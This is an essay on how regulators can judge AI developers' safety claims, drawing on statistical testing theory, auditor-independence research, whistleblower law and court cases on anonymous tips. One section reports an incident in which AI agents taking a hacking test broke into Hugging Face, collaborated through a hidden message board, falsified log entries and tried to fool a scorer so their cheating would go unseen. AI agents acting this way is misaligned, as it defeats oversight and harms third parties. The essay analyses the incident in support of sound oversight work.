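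Tetenov derived this rule in *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016) and put the break-even rate at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes just before approval. This suggests that the usual 5% threshold is stricter than it needs to be for an average drug. Bates and colleagues were more worried because they looked at unusually profitable drugs. They also assumed a fairly low trial cost of $50 million, since a company that expected to fail would spend as little as possible. They worked out what a company could expect to gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules.

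| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval earns $1 billion | Approval earns $10 billion | Approval earns $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

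The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after only one of its two trials had a statistically significant result. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which discourage bluffing. It shows which rules depend on those deterrents but doesn't estimate how many companies bluff.

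### Evidence as the payoff of a bet

An e-value is a measure of evidence that works like the payout on a $1 bet that a product is good. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines it as a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is useless, so nobody can expect to make money by betting on a useless product.

The likelihood ratios for the regulator's short test of a filter, 3 for a pass and 1/7 for a failure, are an e-value. The bet would pay $3 for a pass and about 14 cents for a failure. Since 30% of bad filters and 90% of good ones pass, the average payout is:

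bad filter: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1/7 = 1

good filter: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1/7 ≈ 2.7

An e-value can be read as a return on money spent, unlike the more familiar p-value, which is the probability that a useless product would do at least this well by luck. Suppose a company pays $10 million for a test and receives $10 million times the e-value. If its product is useless, it gets back at most $10 million on average, so it can't expect to profit from the test.

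The reverse also holds. If a useless product never makes money on average under a contract, then the payment divided by the cost of the test averages at most 1 for a useless product, so it is an e-value. Bates and colleagues conclude that the contracts that deter useless products are exactly the e-values multiplied by the cost of the test. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) says that the same average determines both whether the evidence is valid and whether a company has an incentive to enter.

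In these contracts, the payment is a licence to earn profit up to a set limit. The regulator can let each company choose any contract that meets the condition, without knowing how large the company's market is. A company that could earn $1 billion from a good drug will choose a test with a 1% false-approval rate, because that gives it the best chance of a licence for the full amount. If it pretends its market is worth only $100 million, it gets an easier test with a 10% rate, but the licence then limits its profit to $100 million. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) extends this to a menu in which each option has its own threshold, reward and cost, and companies choose according to how confident they are in their products.

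The FDA has no power to cap profits, so it couldn't offer this menu. An AI regulator might be able to cap profits roughly by limiting the number of customers. Bates and colleagues also prove that if a regulator has no idea what share of products are useless, only these contracts protect it in the worst case. A regulator with good reason to think most products are sound could accept some bluffing in order to approve more of the sound ones.

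### Different thresholds under one rule

Suppose two developers submit identical test results for their filters, and a bad filter would score this well 3% of the time. The first developer's test cost 10% of what the developer would earn from approval, and the second's cost 1%. Under the break-even rule, the regulator approves the first filter and rejects the second.

The regulator gave the data the same likelihood ratio in both cases. It required stronger evidence from the second developer because a company with that much to gain would find it worthwhile to submit a bad filter. The second developer could fairly complain that the regulator treated the same data differently because of who sent them, but the regulator applies one formula to every applicant, without naming any company or judging anyone's honesty. This satisfies equal criteria, and a developer's threshold changes if its market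 does. The regulator has to count the profits of everyone who would benefit from approval, or a large company could lower its threshold by applying through a small subsidiary.

Customers of the first developer may still object that the evidence for their filter is weaker. The regulator can avoid this by using the same threshold for every developer and changing the cost of applying instead. With a false-approval rate of 5%, each applicant must risk at least 5% of the profit it would earn, which is $5 million on a profit of $100 million and $50 million on a profit of $1 billion. The regulator could take most of this as a deposit and return it if the filter passes. Identical data would then lead to identical decisions, which fits the merit rule better. But a deposit could keep out a good developer that can't raise the money, and it would have to be slightly larger than these amounts because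 a developer whose bad filter passes by chance also gets it back.

### Cautious companies and flexible tests

Companies often don't know whether their products work. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, find that the regulator then usually needs a stricter threshold than cost divided by profit. If the $10 million drug trial has a false-approval rate of 0.5% and approval earns $1 billion, then by their formula a company would break even by testing a drug that it thinks has only a 0.6% chance of working. Out of 1,000 such drugs, about six work. Five of those would pass the trial, but so would about five of the 994 useless ones, so half of the approvals would be mistakes.

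If approval earns $100 million, a company has to think its drug has at least a 12% chance of working before the same trial is worth paying for. At most about 4% of approvals would then be mistakes. A company's decision to apply is therefore evidence of what it privately believes, and the evidence is stronger when the company has less to gain.

Risk-averse companies need better odds before they apply, so a smaller share of approvals should be mistakes. Shi and colleagues estimate that if the FDA required one trial with a 0.5% false-approval rate, at most 39% of approvals would be mistakes among drugs that are worth $25 billion when effective. The limit falls to 23% if companies are highly risk-averse. But the regulator can't easily measure how risk-averse a company is. If it underestimates this, it may set a threshold so strict that nobody applies.

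*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a company that chooses how large a trial to run. A company that knows its product is worse than the alternatives will run the smallest trial allowed, since a larger one costs more and is less likely to be passed by luck. The regulator can therefore deter such companies by raising the minimum size. There is also a critical approval threshold below which no company with an ineffective product applies. Making the threshold even stricter can't prevent any more false approvals, but it keeps out effective products that would earn little, such as drugs for rare diseases. The regulator may not notice this loss, because it never sees the products whose makers didn't apply.

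Hossain and colleagues use rough public figures to estimate that the critical threshold for a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue is between 10% and 20%. They include research and development in the cost of applying, which is reasonable for a company that decides whether to apply before it develops the drug. A company that learns after development that its drug doesn't work can't recover that money by not applying, so only the remaining cost deters it and the safe threshold is much lower.

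Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, consider companies that watch their results arrive and can stop whenever they like. With an ordinary threshold, a company could wait until chance pushed its results past the threshold, then stop. The paper instead uses an e-process, a running e-value that remains valid whenever the company stops. If the product is useless, the e-value has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100.

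A regulator can use this to reward evidence in stages. If entry costs a company $10 million, the regulator could allow it $50 million of profit when its score reaches 10 and another $500 million when the score reaches 100. A company with a useless product can expect at most $5 million from each stage, so it breaks even at best. An AI developer could similarly release its model to more customers as the filter's score rises, as long as the record includes failures as well as passes. Chugg and colleagues assume that the company pays once at the start and nothing for later rounds. They also cite work that uses related tests in contracts to protect customers of AI services from providers that secretly switch to a weaker model.

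### Applying the rule to AI developers

A filter test may cost very little compared with what a developer earns from its model. If the test costs $100,000 and approval earns $1 billion, the false-approval rate must be no higher than 1 in 10,000 to keep bluffing from being profitable. The regulator's short test passes 30% of bad filters, so a bluffing developer would spend $100,000 for an expected $300 million. Even if the developer spent far more than $100,000 on training the model, that doesn't discourage bluffing, because the money is already spent whether or not it applies.

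Cheap tests also make strong evidence affordable. Suppose the regulator tests a filter on 10,000 randomly chosen requests and allows at most 64 misses. A filter that stops just under 99% of requests will pass less than once in 10,000 times, while one that stops 99.5% will pass about 98% of the time. A good developer can meet the stricter threshold at little extra cost, which drug companies usually can't do because they pay for every patient.

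Adding more requests to the test doesn't help if the test leaves out the filter's weakness. Suppose a developer knows that its filter fails in a language the test doesn't include. The filter will pass every time, so no threshold will deter the developer. A penalty after release might, but if there is only an even chance that anyone discovers the fault, the penalty would have to be about $2 billion, twice the profit.

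The rule also does little about honest mistakes. A developer that is 90% sure its filter works will apply under almost any threshold that a good filter can meet, so the regulator has to rely on the accuracy of the test. Bates and colleagues concede that drug companies seldom know how well their drugs work, but still worry about loose thresholds because companies have a seemingly endless supply of abandoned drugs they could put into trials. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so 20 bad applications for each good one seems less likely. With one bad application for each good one, about 6% of approvals in the first example would be false, instead of 56%. The case for a strict threshold then depends more on how much damage one bad filter could do than on how many companies might bluff.

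The model also assumes that a company needs approval to sell its product. If an AI developer can release its system without approval, a stricter threshold may only lead it to skip the test.

A safety case usually relies on several tests, and their costs affect the threshold too. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) finds that the less a company's total cost rises with the number of tests, the more a regulator should tighten the threshold for each. Suppose a developer wants separate permission to release its model in ten languages, each worth $100 million. If each test costs $10 million, a 10% false-approval rate per language leaves no expected profit from bluffing. If all ten together cost $10 million, the rate for each has to fall to 1%. AI tests are often closer to the second case, because a developer that has built the software for one test can run another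 cheaply. If the developer has to pass the tests in all ten languages before any release, the extra tests only make bluffing harder, and the regulator doesn't need to tighten the threshold for each.

Some claims in a safety case have no false-approval rate, such as the developer's statement that its staff know of no easy way round the filter. The regulator can ask an auditor to look into such a claim, but the auditor is also working for a fee.

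## Weighing an auditor's report

When an outside auditor confirms a developer's claim, the regulator has the auditor's word as well as the developer's. But the developer has often chosen that auditor, paid the fee and decided which files to open. Before she reads the conclusions, an evaluator should find out on what terms the auditor worked:

1. Who chose the auditor?
2. Who paid?
3. What could the auditor inspect?
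4. Who set the tests and the questions?
5. Who could edit the report, delay it or keep it private?

The first thing to check is how the auditor was chosen, because that can affect everything after it. Suppose three firms can audit the filter, and each judges independently and is as accurate as the regulator's short test. If the regulator picks one at random, its approval raises the probability that the filter meets the standard from 50% to 75%. If the developer first asks all three for their opinions and hires one that views the filter favorably, the approval raises the probability only to 60%, even though none of the firms has been dishonest. The effect is the same as if the developer had allowed itself three attempts at the test and reported only a pass.

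A developer's right to keep a report private may do less harm than a right to edit it. If the regulator knows that an audit took place but sees no report, it can infer that the findings were unfavorable. But if the developer has softened the wording, the regulator can't tell what the auditor would have written.

### Auditors that the plants didn't choose

The best evidence about the effects of letting companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported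 to the plant and the regulator.

The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor whose reports proved inaccurate. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it would cost to take the readings and have a laboratory analyse them, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers. The regulator thought so too, and only skimmed the reports.

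All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment. The researchers randomly chose half the plants in each region for a new arrangement with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, fixed in advance, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a modest profit.
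- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of such a back-check was 20%.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than very low ones. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

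Suppose half of all readings are really over the limit and auditors never report a clean plant as dirty. Out of 100 readings, the old auditors would report 79 as within the limit, 50 of them correctly and 29 falsely. A regulator could then be 63% confident that a plant reported as compliant really was. With 6 false reports instead of 29, the regulator could be 89% confident.

The plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), according to a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues think the plants expected the regulator to receive accurate reports, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

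Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more truthfully when the plant hadn't hired them. So a regulator can't use a single reliability figure for all of an audit firm's clients and has to ask about the terms of each job.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment may have worked because a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor for a bad report. The fee paid for real measurements, and because it was above the market rate, auditors had more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Back-checks made it more likely that someone would catch a false reading. Duflo and colleagues also have some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped further in the second year, but they didn't randomise it separately.

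A regulator that copied only the central pool might not get the same results. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. If that holds for auditors, the effect of the good fee in Gujarat may have depended on the back-checks.

Back-checks would also have to be more frequent for AI. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team that falsified a reading at all 15 would have had a 96% chance of at least one back-check. An auditor with two AI clients would have only a 36% chance. With so few audits, the regulator should probably re-check every one, at least in part.

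A regulator can easily repeat an auditor's test of the filter by sending the same requests again. It is harder to check an auditor's finding that managers followed the company's own rules before a release, because a second team would have to read the same files and interview the same people, who now know the questions. Randomly assigning auditors is also less useful when only a few firms are competent to do the work.

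### Payment and inside knowledge

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe how audits of the leading AI companies could work. They observe that developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also propose a waiting period for staff moving between auditors and AI companies, and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

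Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing. That is a reason to check their claim that outside audits are worth the money. But their argument about payment doesn't depend on their credibility, and the Gujarat results support it.

Further evidence comes from finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

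The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, makes a good case that the knowledge of a company's internal teams is valuable. People who have worked on a safety filter for a year know which tests it nearly failed and which of its parts nobody understands. An auditor who has three weeks may spend two of them learning things the team could have told her in a morning.

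The regulator needs to know how much of that knowledge will reach it. Suppose the internal team finds 90% of serious faults and the company reports half of those, so the regulator hears about 45%. An auditor who finds 60% and reports them all would be a better source. If the company instead reported 80% of what its team found, the regulator would hear about 72%, and the internal team would be the better source. These figures are invented, but the disagreement is largely about what share of the faults found each party reports, which outsiders seldom know.

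An auditor can also use the team's knowledge without relying on its conclusions. She can ask the engineers where they would attack the filter, then attack it there herself. It matters which insiders she asks, because they can have different incentives. Research on one credit-rating agency, which Duflo and colleagues also cite, found that its internal surveillance team judged complex debts more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side.

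### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator needs to know how much of an audit's conclusion depends on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to measure this. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the company opens to the auditor | What the auditor still takes on trust | When feasible |
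|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with its safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, records of decisions, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Forecast for early to mid-2026 |
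| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | That nobody has compromised the monitoring equipment | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus surprise inspections and tests of the computer hardware by several separate teams | Very little, though a completely new way of cheating might succeed | Perhaps late 2027 |

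Brundage and colleagues made these forecasts in January 2026 and call their cost figures loose estimates. They thought AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with the methods of the time, and their dates for both depend on heavy investment beginning soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The independence rules also become stricter, from AAL-1, where the auditor mainly has to disclose conflicts of interest, to AAL-3, where funding must come from someone other than the audited company.

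In one example of an AAL-1 conclusion, the auditor has spent three weeks with a model and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. How reassuring this is depends on how likely she was to find such evidence in three weeks if the model did have that ability. If the audit would uncover a dangerous ability 40% of the time and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and raises a 50% belief that the model is safe to 63%. If it would uncover the ability 90% of the time, again with no false alarms, the ratio is 10 and the belief rises to 91%. An auditor should therefore say what she would probably have missed.

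An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and can notice when the company has picked only its favourable results, but she can't rule out a training run that nobody told her about. A reader who believes the company would take any opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on even an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is meant for that reader, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking that countries comply with an arms control treaty.

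An honest audit can also mislead because it covers too little. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company runs many systems at once and may offer the best-behaved one for inspection. The auditor may correctly report that the filter on the developer's main product works, while a preview version for business partners has no filter. Companies also change their systems. If the developer loosens the filter a week after the audit to reduce complaints, the report no longer accurately describes the product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover the whole company and each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change.

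They would also let auditors choose their own measures and run tests out of the company's sight, so that it can't prepare for the next one. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but couldn't pressure the auditor to change its conclusions. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may, which applies the economists' argument about silence.

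### Two reports on the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026, outsiders could compare a company's account of a serious incident with an independent one. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, jointly published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which described what three of their staff had learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

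| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July on |
| Evidence | OpenAI's systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and talks with nine researchers |
| Who set the questions | OpenAI | OpenAI and the investigators, who agreed on seven |
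| Who controlled the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't already public |

OpenAI chose the investigators. They took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They also volunteered that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it shows that refusing a fee doesn't make an auditor independent if she needs the company to let her in next time.

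OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 agent records, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators suspected that much was missing, so they picked random messages from the message board and checked whether the records included the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the analysis and found that the records covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 records chosen by a simpler search, some of which the investigators already had. With these, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and linked six more to an agent in the set.

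The investigators substantially rewrote their report after each later visit. If they had published after the first two days, they would have based the report on a minority of the evidence, selected by the company under investigation. They noted this limit in their early drafts, but many readers would have skipped the note. Any auditor who has one record the company didn't select can do the same check by comparing it with the records the company did select.

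The investigators couldn't question the main model involved, and they had only OpenAI's assurance that nobody had edited the records. There was far too much material to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, even though it was an OpenAI model and agents running on it had taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors late, found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

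The seven questions put to the investigators covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The investigators found that the test did contribute, because many ExploitGym tasks can't be solved in the intended way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. That answer suits OpenAI best, but the investigators had good evidence for it.

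The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted independent investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. But a reader who learns that outsiders investigated the incident could easily assume that they also approved the fixes.

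### Where the reports agree and differ

Both reports attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both describe how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and connect this with unsolvable tasks. OpenAI adds that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

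The reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their methods, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. This account is more worrying because it means the agents tried to hide their cheating. The investigators support it with the agents' recorded reasoning and a timeline, so it deserves more weight than OpenAI's brief description.

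The two accounts also differ about tampering. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 records in which an agent had made the log show a false command or result. All were small tests, and the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different log from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. A regulator should ask OpenAI which log its monitors use and inspect it, because every later claim about what the agents did depends on the answer.

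OpenAI is the only source for other parts of the story. It reports that agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July. Axios reported the missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The admissions hurt OpenAI, so a regulator can largely believe them, but they don't show whether OpenAI left out other warnings.

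OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack. This claim reassures customers and rests partly on OpenAI's own preliminary experiments. The outside investigators thought one of these safeguards would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they hadn't tested this. For now, the claim should be marked as asserted.

The same applies to findings that OpenAI attributes to other experts. OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to validate OpenAI's understanding of the attack. In a later report, OpenAI described CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. An evaluator who can't read CrowdStrike's findings must rely on OpenAI's account of them.

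Reading the reports together can fill some gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues don't quote them either, but they report that the agents were told to use only the intended method and that they would fail otherwise. So, at least at the start, the agents weren't following orders when they attacked another company.

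Hugging Face had published its own account in July and had firsthand knowledge of what happened on its servers. Forlini found the account more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. It is the only one of the three accounts that starts from records OpenAI didn't hold. METR and Redwood drew their own conclusions, but from material OpenAI gave them, so their report isn't a fully independent source.

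### Laws and pledges

A law can regulate auditors closely but still let companies choose and pay them. After accounting scandals in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body that can investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the financial regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Brundage and colleagues want a similar oversight body for AI auditors.

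In the European Union, AI companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code expects signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A company may go without them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The company appoints the evaluators, so an EU official who receives their report should ask how many other evaluators the company considered.

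State legislators have taken up AI auditing in Illinois, with SB 315, and in California, with two bills introduced in 2025. As introduced, California's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in court if its system caused harm. Developers would then have good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so it would matter more for the state to recheck certifiers' work than to keep a register of auditors.

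In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Working inside a company for months should help evaluators learn what is missing from the files they are given, which METR and Redwood didn't know at first. But the pledges are voluntary. A company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement, and it may keep control of what they publish, so a regulator should ask to see the contract.

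Even evaluators who work inside a company can ask only for records they have reason to think exist. The person who knows which ones to ask for is often an employee.

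## Weighing a whistleblower's disclosure

An employee who tells a regulator which records to ask for may lose her job. Most whistleblowing laws deal with that risk by settling whether her employer may punish her. How far the regulator should believe her is a separate decision, usually made by different people. A tribunal can find that the law protects her even though her report was wrong. Regulators can also rely on a test log from someone no law protects.

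### Why lawmakers stopped asking about motive

Britain used to make protection depend partly on why the employee spoke. The Employment Rights Act 1996 generally required workers to make disclosures in good faith. The Act didn't define the phrase, but according to the UK government's notes on the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*, courts held that a worker probably lacked good faith if her main purpose was something other than correcting the wrongdoing. An employee who truthfully reported a hidden test failure could lose her case because she mostly wanted to embarrass her manager.

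Dame Janet Smith questioned this rule in her inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of his patients. *Whistleblower Protection in the UK* (2013), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, reports her objection that the rule tested the messenger instead of the message. She thought disclosures would benefit the public even if the motives behind them weren't entirely altruistic.

The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* removed the words "in good faith" from UK whistleblowing law and required instead that the worker reasonably believe the disclosure to be in the public interest. Someone acting out of spite can meet that condition, though a tribunal may cut their compensation by up to 25% for bad faith.

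The U.S. Congress went further for federal employees in the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*. A disclosure doesn't lose protection because of the employee's motive, or because she made it orally, off duty or long after the events. *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act* (2013), a presentation by the government's personnel office, OPM, explains that courts and an appeals board had been denying protection to people whom Congress meant to protect. A tribunal treats the employee's belief as reasonable if a disinterested observer could reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing from the essential facts that the employee knew or could easily have found out.

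The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) takes a similar position in its preamble. To be protected, people who report breaches of EU law need reasonable grounds to believe, given what they know at the time, that their report is true. Their motives "should be irrelevant". They keep their protection if they make an honest mistake, but not if they knowingly report something false. The directive also covers people who have reasonable suspicions but no positive evidence, though not those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours or information that is already fully public.

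An employer could object that these rules help a bad worker who expects to be dismissed and files a report to protect herself. The directive partly answers this objection by leaving employers free to take decisions that the report didn't prompt. It also lets member states handle purely personal disputes between colleagues through other procedures. Still, an employer that dismisses her may have to prove its reasons in court, which costs money even when the reasons are good.

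Protecting whistleblowers only if they acted in good faith seems worse than protecting them whatever their motives. People who expose their employer have often fallen out with it, sometimes because they raised the same problem internally and nobody acted. A good-faith requirement would give the employer's lawyers every reason to spend the hearing on the whistleblower's character, and others with mixed motives would learn to keep quiet.

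### Protected and still mistaken

A whistleblower can have reasonable grounds for a belief that turns out to be false. Suppose 100 employees at different companies each notice that a failed test is missing from their employer's submission, and each reasonably suspects concealment. At 60 of the companies, the test had used an obsolete version of the filter, and the developer was right to leave it out. All 100 employees deserve protection, but a regulator who has only their letters should put the chance of concealment in any one case at 40%.

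The directive may not protect an employee who repeats a rumour about a deleted log, but the log may really be missing. The regulator can ask for the log without first deciding whether she had the right to disclose the rumour.

Motive can matter again when the regulator decides how far to believe a claim it can't check, but the effect is often small. In the earlier example of the employee with a grievance, her accusation still lowered the estimated probability that the filter meets its standard from 50% to 22%. A disinterested source would have lowered it to 15%. An official who throws the letter away because of the grievance leaves the estimate at 50%.

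### A letter to the Bloomingdale police

Courts have had to weigh accusations from people they know nothing about. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an anonymous handwritten letter that police in Bloomingdale, a suburb of Chicago, received in May 1978. The letter said that a local couple, Sue and Lance Gates, lived by selling drugs. Sue would drive their car to Florida on 3 May, leave it to be loaded with drugs, and fly home. Lance would fly down a few days later and drive it back. The letter also said the couple had more than $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement.

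A detective found that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched him arrive and go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates. Early the next morning he left with a woman and drove north on a highway that travellers to Chicago often used. A judge issued a search warrant based on the letter and these observations, and police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car.

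The Supreme Court had to decide whether the judge had enough evidence *before* the search. It was inclined to agree with the Illinois courts that the letter alone wouldn't have been enough, since it gave virtually no sign that its writer was honest and no sign of how he knew what he claimed. The Illinois courts had also required any tip to establish two things separately, that the informant was truthful or reliable and that he had a sound basis for what he knew. An anonymous letter can hardly ever establish the first, whatever the police find out afterwards.

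The Supreme Court replaced the separate tests with a single judgment about all the circumstances, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. If an informant has an unusually good record of predicting certain crimes, a search may be justified even if he doesn't explain how he knows about the latest one. Even if the police doubt an informant's motives, his tip gains weight when he describes explicitly and in detail something he says he saw himself.

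The police checks gave the Court reasons to trust the Gates letter that the letter itself lacked. The Court reasoned that someone who is right about some things is more likely to be right about others. It also distinguished easily obtained facts from other people's future actions, which are hard to predict. The letter's author knew the couple's rather odd travel plans, so he probably heard them from the couple or from someone they trusted.

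Justice Stevens dissented, pointing out that Sue was in the car going north when, according to the letter, she should have been on a plane. The majority replied that informants don't have to be infallible. An evaluator should give such an error some weight, since a person who is guessing will make more of them. But plans change, so an insider can report a plan correctly and still be wrong about what happens.

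### A boy in a plaid shirt

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) concerned a tip with much less support. An anonymous caller told Miami police that a young black man in a plaid shirt was standing at a particular bus stop with a gun. Officers found three young black men there, one of them in a plaid shirt. They saw no gun or suspicious movement, but they searched all three and found a gun in the pocket of the one in the plaid shirt, who was 15.

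The Court ruled unanimously that the search was unlawful. The caller had described the boy accurately, but anyone passing the bus stop could have done that. The description helped police find the person the caller was accusing, but it did not show that the caller knew about a hidden gun. The caller had also predicted nothing, so the police had no way to test what he knew.

Florida's argument that the description proved correct would apply if a letter about the filter gave the developer's address, the model's name and its release date. The regulator could confirm every detail on the company's website without learning anything about the filter.

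Finding the gun didn't make the search lawful, because the Court judged the officers by what they knew beforehand. A regulator should review its own decisions the same way. If it opened an inquiry because of a worthless letter and happened to find a fault, it shouldn't conclude that its staff assess letters well.

Cases like these two, in which both accusations were correct, also don't show how often anonymous tips are right, because a defendant asks a court to exclude evidence only when the police have found some. Officers searched the two other young men at the bus stop and found nothing, so those men had no evidence to exclude.

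Both cases concern the state's power to search people and homes, so a regulator shouldn't copy their thresholds. Asking a licensed company for a test log intrudes far less than searching a teenager's pockets, so a regulator can reasonably do it on weaker grounds. But the reasoning in both cases about which details are informative still applies.

### Details that an outsider couldn't know

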